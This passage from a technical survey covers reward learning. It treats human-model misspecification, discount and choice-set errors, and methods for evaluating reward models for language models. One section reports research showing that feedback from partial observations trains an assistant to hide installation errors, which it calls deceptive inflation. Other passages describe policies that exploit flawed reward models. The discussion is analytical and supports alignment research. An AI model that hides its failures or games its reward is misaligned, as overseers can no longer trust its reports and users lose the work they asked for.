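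A more practical approach is to learn the human model from tasks where the person's reward is already known, then use it where the reward is unknown. This avoids the impossibility argument because the known rewards provide the missing information, but it assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. Skalse and Abate report that in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tested learning the human model and the reward in two steps, and found significant practical difficulties.

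### How much error a human model tolerates

If some error is unavoidable, the next best thing is a human model that tolerates it. Let $f$ be the assumed model and $g$ the rule the person actually follows. A learner with unlimited data finds a reward $R_h$ for which $f(R_h)$ matches the observed behaviour $g(R^\star)$, where $R^\star$ is the true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* calls $f$ *$\epsilon$-robust* to $g$ if

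$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; d(R_1,R_2) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2,$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards with the same policy order and 1 for rewards with opposite orders. The definition also requires that the learned reward be within $\epsilon$ of the true one when the model is correct, that the person never behave in a way the model says is impossible, and that $f$ and $g$ differ.

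The Boltzmann model meets this definition exactly when the person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person whose reward is within $\epsilon$ of their own. The same holds for the maximum-causal-entropy model. This answers the question completely but is hard to apply to a real person. An earlier paper by Skalse and Abate gives more usable conditions for when the learned reward keeps exactly the right best policies or policy order:

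| Assumed model | Best policies are right if | Policy order is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
| Boltzmann | The person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only the precision $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The Boltzmann model's tolerance is useful because many people who don't follow its formula still choose good actions more often than bad ones. Suppose the person in the two-state example has a precision of 1 at x but 3 at y, so that they move 73 percent of the time at y instead of 58 percent. A learner that assumes a precision of 1 everywhere overestimates by a factor of three how much worse staying at y is than moving. It still finds that moving is best in both states. But it ranks going to x and staying there above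 going to y and staying there, although under the true reward staying at x earns nothing and staying at y earns half a point on average.

### Small differences in behaviour

*Quantifying the Sensitivity* proves that a nearly correct model of human behaviour does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred reward. The result applies to any model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behaviour, including the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models.

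The simplest case is a person who hardly cares about the outcome. With the original two-state reward divided by 100, a Boltzmann-rational person with a precision of 1 moves from x 50.17 percent of the time. With the sign of that small reward also reversed, the figure is 49.75 percent. A slight habit of staying put could lower the first figure to the second, and a learner whose model omits the habit would infer a reward that ranks all policies in the opposite order.

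According to the paper, this example is not very worrying by itself, since few people are likely to have such tiny rewards. But requiring the reward to be large doesn't solve the problem, because almost all of a large reward can be potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour. One would have to know that the part that does affect behaviour is large enough, which means knowing how much the person cares.

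### A wrong discount rate

Human models also need a discount rate, and published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. Suppose someone decides each evening whether to exercise. Exercising gives a reward of −4 that evening and 6 the next day, and staying in gives 0. Their daily discount factor is 0.5, so exercising is worth −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1. With a precision of 1, they exercise on 27 percent of evenings, and the learner can calculate this value from that frequency.

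If the learner knows that the benefit is 6 points but assumes a discount of 0.9, it looks for a cost $c$ that satisfies

$$-c + 0.9 \times 6 = -1,$$

and finds 6.4 points instead of 4. It has mistaken impatience for dislike. Now suppose a gym offers a class that brings its 6 points on the same evening. The class is worth 2 points to the person, but −0.4 under the learned reward, so an assistant that uses this reward will turn it down.

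In this example, a smaller error in the discount does less harm, and any assumed discount below 0.83 leads to the right decision about the class. The worst case arises when the learner doesn't know the benefit either. It could infer a cost of 91 points and a benefit of 100, since −91 + 90 = −1. Or it could infer a gain of 89 points in the evening and a loss of 100 the next day, since 89 − 90 = −1. At the person's own discount, exercising would be worth −41 points under the first reward and +39 under the second. Even if the assumed discount were 0.501, large enough rewards would produce errors of the same size.

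*Quantifying the Sensitivity* proves that this happens in every environment where actions make a difference. If the assumed discount is wrong by any amount, none of the three standard models can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. The same is true of the assumed dynamics, because S'-redistribution then has the same effect as potential shaping does here. A reward of zero everywhere is never more than 0.5 from the true reward, so a learner with a slightly wrong discount has no better guarantee than one that ignores the data and returns zero.

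This result is less damaging for imitation than for understanding what someone wants. Under the Boltzmann model, the learned reward combined with the wrong discount reproduces how the person values the actions in each state. An agent that optimises this reward with the same wrong discount, in the same environment, therefore picks the actions that are best for the person. The error causes harm when someone changes the discount or the environment, as with the gym class, or reads the reward as a description of what the person wants.

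### Worst cases and typical cases

A model fails the definition of robustness if it goes wrong for even one pair of reward functions, so the theorems don't imply that a typical learned reward is badly wrong. If the true and learned rewards both belong to a smaller set of plausible functions, that set may exclude the worst pairs. For example, assuming the wrong discount factor doesn't change which policies are best if each reward function in the set rewards only one kind of step. How much such restrictions help depends on people's actual rewards, which the theorems don't cover.

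Experimental results are more hopeful. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues simulated people with a range of biases from the psychological literature. According to Skalse and Abate, these experiments confirm that a wrong human model can cause large errors in the learned reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. So it's worth making human models more accurate, even though no particular level of accuracy guarantees a small error.

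The experiments also showed that an irrational person can reveal more than a rational one, if the learner models the irrationality correctly. Suppose someone can choose between a small nearby reward and a distant one worth 10 points. A patient person chooses the distant reward whether the nearby one is worth 2 points or 8. A short-sighted person who values the distant reward at half takes the nearby one only if it is worth more than 5, so their choice shows whether its value is above or below 5. In all three test environments, some biases led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. But a learner that mistook the short-sighted person for a patient one would wrongly conclude, from seeing them take the nearby reward, that it is worth more than 10.

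### Options the person never considered

A human model also has to specify what options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

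Suppose the robot initially considers it equally likely that the shopper values the cheap pack 2 points above the flashy one or 2 points below it. If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, buying it is no evidence either way. But a robot that applies the Boltzmann formula to both packs with a precision of 1 becomes 88 percent confident that the shopper prefers the flashy one. After three such purchases, it is 99.8 percent confident.

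Freedman and colleagues classify errors in the robot's list of the options a person chose from. They ask whether the person considered the best option, and whether the robot's list is too long, too short, or wrong in both ways. They tested each kind of error in simulations where a person demonstrates a route across a grid containing lava. The median regret was zero for every kind, so the errors often made no difference to what the robot did. The worst results came when the person had missed the best option and the robot's list was wrong in both ways. Regret could then be ten times the maximum reached when only one of these was true. In the extreme case, the best option the person knows about is the worst on the robot's list, and the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

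Some errors about which options a person considered cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same option from a long list as from a short one. If a robot that wrongly assumes the long list does worse than it would with the correct list, then a robot that wrongly assumes the short list does better by the same amount. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely. That condition seems optimistic, because real people probably overlook options more often than designers do.

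In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, as the word "goal" suggests. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal. The person's demonstration crossed lava, and the robot took it as evidence that the person preferred crossing lava to taking the safe route. This small and natural mistake caused a large regret of 0.67 points, in a task where reaching the goal earns 2.

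### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Comparisons mostly avoid errors about which options the person had, because the learner selects the two clips the person chooses between. But the clips may not show everything that matters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people judge an AI system's behaviour from incomplete observations, as they do when a language model uses tools or reads web pages in the background.

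In their model, a person who sees the observations $o$ forms a belief $B(\xi \mid o)$ about which trajectory $\xi$ produced them. The person then follows the Boltzmann formula, but compares expected returns under this belief instead of actual returns. A standard learner doesn't know this. If each trajectory always produces the same observations $O(\xi)$, then with unlimited data it learns, up to a constant, the return as it looks to the person:

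$$G_{\text{obs}}(\xi) = \sum_{\xi'} B\big(\xi' \mid O(\xi)\big)\,G(\xi').$$

One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error is worth −4, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because it is harder to repair. Doing nothing is worth 0. The evaluator reads only the log. When it is blank, they think there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20 percent chance that it hid a failure, so they give a blank log an expected value of −1 point.

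| What the assistant does | True expected return | Return as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With a precision of 1, the evaluator prefers a blank log to one showing an error in 95 percent of comparisons. Training on these comparisons produces an assistant that hides its errors. The evaluator is right about what they want, and more comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the mistake. If they knew that this assistant always hides its errors, they would read a blank log as a sign of failure and correctly rate the policy at 0.5.

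Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where the assistant causes the evaluator to overestimate its performance more than the best policy would. In *overjustification*, the assistant gives up true reward to stop the evaluator from underestimating its performance. For example, if evaluators doubt that a silent installation worked, the assistant might fill the log with unnecessary detail. Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't truly best must show at least one of these problems. The theorem assumes that each trajectory determines what the evaluator sees, and it holds even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

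### Modelling what the evaluator believes

If the learner knew the evaluator's beliefs, it could interpret the feedback correctly. In the installation example, it would know that the rating of a blank log is a mixture:

$$0.8\,G(\text{nothing}) + 0.2\,G(\text{hidden failure}) = -1.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values of 0 and −5 satisfy it, but so do −5 and 15, which would make hidden failures the best outcome. Lang and colleagues show that accounting for beliefs sometimes removes all ambiguity, but that any ambiguity left can allow arbitrarily high regret. Here, showing the evaluator one full record in which the assistant did nothing would resolve the ambiguity, because it would fix $G(\text{nothing})$ at 0 and the equation would then give −5 for a hidden failure.

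It isn't realistic to write down a person's probability for every possible trajectory. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs by features instead. Let $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ be how strongly feature $\omega$ is present in a trajectory, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and $R_\omega$ how much they value it. The true return and the evaluator's rating are then

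$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

The learner knows the ratings, the true features and the believed features, and must infer the values $R_\omega$. Lang and Forré proved that the ratings determine the return of every trajectory if each possible trajectory's true features are a weighted sum of feature combinations the evaluator believed they saw. This condition is also necessary unless the learner has other information about the values, such as a known relation between two of them.

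They illustrate this with an evaluator who rates computer code. In a simplified version, the only features are whether the code works and whether it has a security flaw. The evaluator gives 3 points to a working program without a flaw, and also to a working program whose flaw they miss. The learner can infer that working code is worth 3 points, but it has no information about the value of flaws, so even a reward function that favours them fits the data perfectly. If the evaluator then notices a flaw in another working program and rates that program at −2, the learner can work out that a flaw lowers the score by 5 points. It can then lower its score for the program with the missed flaw from 3 to −2, even though the evaluator never corrected that rating.

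An evaluator can make mistakes as long as the learner knows about them and the evaluator recognises each important feature somewhere. If no evaluator notices a certain kind of flaw, the learner can't tell from their ratings how bad it is. The method also assumes that the return is a weighted sum of features and that the learner knows which features matter. Finally, it assumes that the learner knows what the evaluator believes. This assumption comes from outside the ratings, as Armstrong and Mindermann say some assumption must.

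Lang and Forré show that the belief model need not be exact. A richer model can replace the exact one if it can reproduce every combination of returns and ratings that the exact model allows, and if the ratings still determine the return. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain human concepts in a form that simple linear methods can extract, but they don't test this preliminary proposal. A richer model has more unknown values, so it needs more varied feedback to determine them.

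### People who are still learning

The human models so far assume that people act consistently, but someone who has just started a task is still finding out what works, or even what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a *predictor* that watches such a person, the *learner*. The learner sees the reward after each action, while the predictor sees only the actions and must estimate the reward function as it goes along. The paper's example is a system that recommends films to someone who is still discovering which genres they enjoy.

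The predictor's error is assessed with three measures, each summed over $T$ steps. The weakest is the true reward lost by always taking the action that the current estimate rates highest. A stricter one compares the choice probabilities that the Boltzmann formula gives for the estimated and true rewards. The strictest is the largest error in the estimated value of any action.

The results depend on how the learner improves. One possibility is a *no-regret* learner, whose total loss compared with always taking the best action is at most some $f(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$. The average loss per step then goes to zero. The predictor can simply give 1 point to whatever the learner did last and 0 to everything else. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single state, the total loss from following these estimates is at most

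$$1 + f(T).$$

With several states, the predictor copies the learner's last action in each state, and the number of states replaces the 1. But under the two stricter measures, no method can guarantee that the average error goes to zero. As with perfect demonstrations, someone who watches only thrillers shows that they like no other genre more, but not how much they like the others.

The learner may instead choose by the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. The predictor can then calculate the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the learner has chosen each action so far, as it would for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who already knows the rewards.

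Suppose a viewer with a precision of 1 enjoys thrillers 1 point more than comedies, but picks equally often from both for the first 100 films before they realise this. After that, they choose thrillers 73 percent of the time. The predictor's typical estimates of the difference are:

| Films watched | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

Early exploration distorts the estimate for a long time, but its influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the learner's total error over $T$ steps grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the predictor's total error under the strictest measure grows slightly faster, roughly like $\sqrt{T \log T}$, so the predictor's average error per step goes to zero. A similar bound holds with several states if errors in rarely visited states count for less.

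The bound gets worse as the learner's least frequent choice gets rarer, so it is weak for actions people almost never take. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that better bounds exist for this kind of learner under the other two measures. With one state, the strictest measure already bounds the loss from following the estimates. If no action's estimated value is off by more than $e$, choosing the action with the highest estimate loses at most $2e$.

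These guarantees also require the learner's estimates to eventually become correct. A viewer who disliked their first thriller and then avoids the genre may never discover that they would enjoy other thrillers. The predictor would infer that the viewer dislikes thrillers, and observing the viewer for longer would only strengthen that inference.

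## Judging reward models when the true reward is unknown

EPIC, DARD and STARC all measure how far a learned reward is from a true one. A simulator can supply the true reward, but nobody can write down the right score for every answer a language model might give. People can judge only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and parts of words) allows $10^{500}$ different texts of 100 tokens.

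### A distance for single answers

The formulas themselves become simpler for language models. If a whole answer counts as one action, the episode ends after one step, so shaping amounts to an offset for each prompt. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes it:

$$c(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[r(x,Y)\big],$$

where the answers $Y$ to prompt $x$ come from some fixed language model. This is value-adjusted levelling with that language model as the fixed policy. EPIC's correlation formula then turns two sets of centred scores into a distance. As long as every prompt and answer has some weight, the distance is zero exactly when the two reward models rank all policies identically.

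Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 3 and 1, and two answers to a medical question −1 and −4. The table compares this model with two others.

| Reward model | Cooking answers | Medical answers | Plain correlation with the original | Correlation after centring | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scores raised by 5 | 3, 1 | 4, 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Every preference reversed | 1, 3 | −4, −1 | 0.51 | −1 | 1 |

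Without centring, the model that reverses every preference looks more like the original than the one with a harmless offset.

No published study appears to have applied EPIC, DARD or STARC to reward models that score a chatbot's answers. Nyanhongo and colleagues list language-model benchmarks as related work and note that shaping can distort evaluations of reward models too, but they didn't apply their own distance to language models. The closest work is probably Lee and colleagues' regret bound, which uses an error centred on each prompt.

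Coverage would be a problem even if the true reward were known. Suppose the original language model gave a certain answer one time in a million, and training made that answer almost certain. The factor $K$ in EPIC's regret bound would then be about a million.

### Using a trusted stand-in

Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in for the true reward, which could be a reward model trained on a large set of human data. The triangle inequality can then bound how far a learned reward is from the true reward, but only if someone knows how far the stand-in is from the true reward.

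A mediocre stand-in for the true reward may be useless for choosing between good candidates. Suppose the stand-in is 0.3 from the true reward, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.82. A candidate 0.1 from the stand-in is then between 0.2 and 0.4 from the true reward, and a candidate 0.2 from the stand-in is between 0.1 and 0.5 from the true reward, so either could be the better one.

Researchers often use a stand-in for the true reward but rarely measure its error. For example, Razin and colleagues treated an open reward model called ArmoRM as the true reward. This is enough to study how one reward affects training on another, but it doesn't show whether ArmoRM is right. To check that, people would have to judge many answers, including the unusual ones that an optimised policy might favour.

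### When reward models agree

Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward models that come from different methods or data and looking for clusters. They consider larger clusters more likely to be correct, because several methods have arrived at a similar result. They propose examining one model in a cluster closely and using the regret bound to extend the conclusions to the others.

Agreement is good evidence only if the models make their mistakes independently. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) provides a way to check this. He asked language models whether 7,793 summaries were supported by their source articles, and compared the answers with human labels. None of the models was more than 73.9 percent accurate, yet GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89 percent of the time.

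If two models that accurate made independent errors, they would agree only 61 percent of the time, and 89 percent of their shared answers would match the human labels. With the agreement that Gehrmann observed, at most 77 percent of the shared answers can match the labels, so a second model's agreement added almost no evidence that an answer was right.

Some of these apparent errors are probably labeling mistakes, since human annotators agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time. If annotators err independently, each label has about a 16 percent chance of being wrong, and the models' true accuracy is about 85 percent. The two models would still both be wrong on about 9 percent of summaries, four times the rate expected if the models' errors were independent.

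Reward models from different developers can also share a base language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines ten open reward models from a public leaderboard. They come from five developers, but six build on versions of Meta's Llama and the other four on Google's Gemma 2. If a bias comes from the base model, the reward models built on it may share that bias. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can also share whatever those comparisons left out.

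Disagreement between reward models is more informative than agreement. If two models are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward. A developer can therefore use disagreement to find prompts that people should judge, but agreement on the other prompts doesn't show that the scores are right.

### Benchmarks of good and bad answers

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, which is how often the model gives the better of two answers a higher score. RewardBench, from 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for this. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models when used for training.

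*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked AI systems. Outside the ties subset, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25 percent of the time. The table shows the subsets and the scores of the best reward model at the time, an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2.

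| Subset | Prompts | What a reward model has to recognise | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Invented facts and other basic errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Whether the answer obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | When to help and when to refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers that stay on topic | 98.4 |
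| Ties | 102 | Several equally good answers, such as different colours of the rainbow | 81.2 |

A program can check whether a response follows precise instructions, but other labels rest on judgement. For factuality, Malik and colleagues accepted a label when two language models independently agreed on it, and then spot-checked examples. This relies on agreement being a sign of correctness, so a reward model could lose points for being right where both language models were wrong.

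Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how useful a reward model is for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They tried 113 reward models on prompts from seven other benchmarks, with 16 candidate answers per prompt. The models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

A higher RewardBench 2 score did not reliably lead to better results in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. When the reward model was a good match for the language model, any RewardBench 2 score between 49.8 and 68.5 led to a similar result, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model that had learned from the same preferences without a separate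 reward model. Reward models built on a different base model, or trained on different kinds of prompts, led to much worse results, even when they had top scores. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the method that produced a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

One reason for the difference is that best-of-N sampling leaves the language model unchanged, so the reward model only scores the kinds of answers the language model already gives. Training changes those answers. Malik and colleagues also reported the best intermediate version from each training run, so a policy that improved and then got worse would still look good. A developer without trusted benchmarks for the task would not know which version to keep.

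### Newer benchmarks

RewardBench 2 is still in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) evaluates its models on it and on older benchmarks, one of which includes 16,038 human preference pairs. Newer benchmarks test abilities that RewardBench 2 covers poorly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists one for personal preferences and another for document-length answers, which tests whether an answer's length or the position of an error affects the score.

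*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria for what that user wanted. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters scored the first answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5. The best reward model chose the answer that met the criteria 75.9 percent of the time in its strongest subject area.

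In the main test, the reward models didn't receive the user's history, so this result doesn't show that they detected what each user wanted. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, with helpfulness ratings of about 4.4 compared with 4.9 for the chosen ones, which may have helped the reward models choose. Giving ordinary reward models the user's history made them less accurate.

Ma and colleagues have weak evidence for their claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on the benchmark and by the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. With six models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The paper's narrow confidence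 intervals are for each model's accuracy, not for these correlations.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy only measures whether the better answer scores higher, but training also depends on how much higher. Suppose a language model gives a terrible answer once in 1,000 times, and otherwise gives good and mediocre answers equally often. The true rewards are 1 for a good answer, 0 for a mediocre one and −1 for a terrible one. A reward model that scores them 1, 0.99 and −1 is perfectly accurate. But the good answer's lead over the mediocre one is a hundredth of what it should be, so training hardly favours the good answer. Rescaling the scores to the usual range doesn't help, because the terrible answer's low score means they already span that range.

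The centred distance on the language model's own answers would reveal this defect if the true reward were known. It is 0.64 here, close to the 0.71 between two uncorrelated rewards.

In Razin and colleagues' proof that nearly equal scores slow training down, the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

$$\big(\text{average variance of the scores}\big)^{-1/3},$$

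where the variance is over the language model's initial answers to each prompt. They then tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with ArmoRM standing in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from other models. They also made a reward that ranks everything as ArmoRM does but separates the answers less. The table shows some of these rewards after the researchers adjusted them all to the same scale.

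| Reward used for training | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Learned from half of each | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Learned from other models' answers | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, little separation | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| ArmoRM itself | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

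The perfectly accurate reward with little separation raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the learned rewards even raised it more than ArmoRM itself did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the artificial reward combined perfect accuracy with low variance. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

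A reward model's accuracy matters more when training continues. In longer runs with a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the language model's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause this decline. Training with accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with less change to the language model.

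In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, to train several language models. The best reward model differed from one language model to another, so a single leaderboard isn't enough for every developer to choose a reward model. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score produced the greatest variance and the largest rise in its own scores, but because it was inaccurate, it didn't produce the largest rise in true reward.

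### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when a language model optimises a reward model too far. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. As optimisation continued, the larger model's scores rose and then fell, while the scores from the reward model used for training kept rising. More recent work shows that a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks may not predict this decline.

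*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two *generative* reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. Lai and colleagues then used each to train the same language model. The rewards rose steadily in both cases, but answer quality kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

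A reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly ranks a kind answer above a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the kind answer uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements can earn reward by adding bullet points without becoming kinder.

Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each judgement and check whether the reward model's reasons matched it. On RewardBench 2, the reasons didn't match for 36.7 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 20.1 percent for Qwen3-14B. They then tested how well two measures predicted the quality of the trained policies.

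| Measure | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Correct choice with matching reasons | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

These are correlations across a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained specifically to give better reasons. The second measure also depends on Gemini-3-Pro being right, since it wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches. Lai and colleagues checked its judgements against human annotators, but Gemini-3-Pro and a reward model could still give the same bad reason without either identifying it as bad. A written explanation may also differ from what determined the choice.

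Training reward models on reasons as well as choices improved the resulting policies. The original language model averaged 53.9 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. Its average rose to 59.4 after training with a 14-billion-parameter reward model that had learned only from right and wrong choices, and to 61.7 with one that also had to give matching reasons.

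### A ladder of policies

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes a test for agents that act over many steps. It needs neither a true reward nor a policy trained on the candidate reward. The test, called the *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient* (PPAC), uses pairs of trajectories that start in the same state, one preferred and one rejected. It builds a series of steadily better policies, then checks whether the candidate reward ranks them in the same order.

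1. An imitation-learning algorithm estimates from the preferred trajectories how valuable each action is, $Q(s,a)$, assuming that the agent acts like the expert afterwards.
2. Another algorithm imitates the rejected trajectories, which gives the weakest policy, $\pi_1$.
3. Repeated updates shift this policy towards the actions with the highest estimated value:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

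4. The tester runs the policies, ranks them by their return under the candidate reward, and calculates the rank correlation with the order in which the updates produced them. PPAC is the average over the starting states.

A score of 1 means that the two policy orders are identical, and −1 means that they are opposite. A candidate reward that swaps only the top two of five policies scores 0.9. In theory, potential shaping and positive scaling don't affect the score.

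Wang and colleagues tested the method in mazes where an agent must fetch a key to open a door, and on a simulated running robot. They compared PPAC with an existing measure that checks only whether a reward matches people's choices in the original comparisons.

| Candidate reward | Existing measure, both tasks | PPAC, maze | PPAC, robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward, shaped | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
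| With a small bonus for another goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| With a large bonus for another goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Uninformative | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC distinguished rewards that the simpler measure treated as equally good. It also scored the shaped reward correctly, whereas an estimated STARC distance did not. The uninformative rewards show why the scores need careful interpretation. A reward that encodes no preference should score near 0, but in the maze this reward was a constant, and if the constant is positive, slow policies collect more of it because their episodes last longer.

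The method's main assumption is that all preferred trajectories come from a single policy that is optimal under the true reward. This was nearly true in the experiments, because the researchers produced the preferred trajectories with agents trained on the true reward. With human comparisons, "preferred" often means only the better of two poor attempts. The series of policies then leads towards mediocre behaviour, so it doesn't test whether a reward would score better behaviour higher. The first step also has to estimate the value of actions the expert never took, but optimal behaviour alone doesn't show how bad those actions are.

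An exact update does not always improve the policy from every state, although Wang and colleagues state that it does. Suppose a walker can take a safe path worth 0 points or a ledge, where a careful step earns 1 point and a careless one loses 10. The expert takes the ledge and steps carefully. The weakest policy takes the ledge half the time and steps carefully there once in 1,000 times, for an expected return of −4.99. An update with $\alpha = 10$ makes it take the ledge 52.5 percent of the time but step carefully there only 0.3 percent of the time, and the expected return falls to −5.23. The ledge is the better choice for an expert, but this policy hasn't yet learned to step carefully on it. A perfect reward would therefore get a lower score for ranking these two policies correctly.

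The high scores for the true reward suggest that such reversals were rare in the two test tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is evidence only about behaviour similar to that in the comparisons, and that the method becomes unreliable when there are few comparisons. They didn't test it on language models, where each step of the series would require adjusting the model and collecting its answers.

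### Checkable rewards and written rubrics

When a program can check the result, as with mathematical answers, code and precise instructions, developers can use that check as the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, unlike learned reward models, these checks need no retraining as the policy improves. Lai and colleagues still consider human preferences indispensable for subjective tasks and others that no program can check.

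*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared a simple right-or-wrong reward for mathematics training with a learned *process reward model*, which scores the steps of a solution. The best 3-billion-parameter model solved 70.8 percent of 500 test problems with the right-or-wrong reward and 71.4 percent with the learned one. The difference is three problems, well within chance, and the learned reward also used part of the computing budget.

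Training on a checkable reward can be slow even if the reward is always correct. If a language model solves a problem half the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has a variance of 0.25. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the variance is only 0.0001. When all the training problems are that hard, Razin and colleagues' lower bound on training time is about 14 times as high as when the model solves each problem half the time.

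The check may also measure only part of what people want. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and code can pass its tests and still have a security flaw. In Wilhelm and Kao's experiments, the amount of training that gave the most correct final answers was often not the amount that gave the best reasoning, as rated by a separate judge. Someone still had to decide which measure was closer to the real goal.

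For open-ended tasks, some developers use *rubrics*, lists of written criteria that a language model checks one by one. For medical advice, the criteria might be that the answer mentions side effects and says when to see a doctor. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained three small language models with rubric rewards on real user requests, using GPT-4.1-mini to check the criteria. This training consistently improved the models on three benchmarks. But GPT-4.1 judged the results, and because it comes from the same model family as the checker, both may have missed the same flaws.

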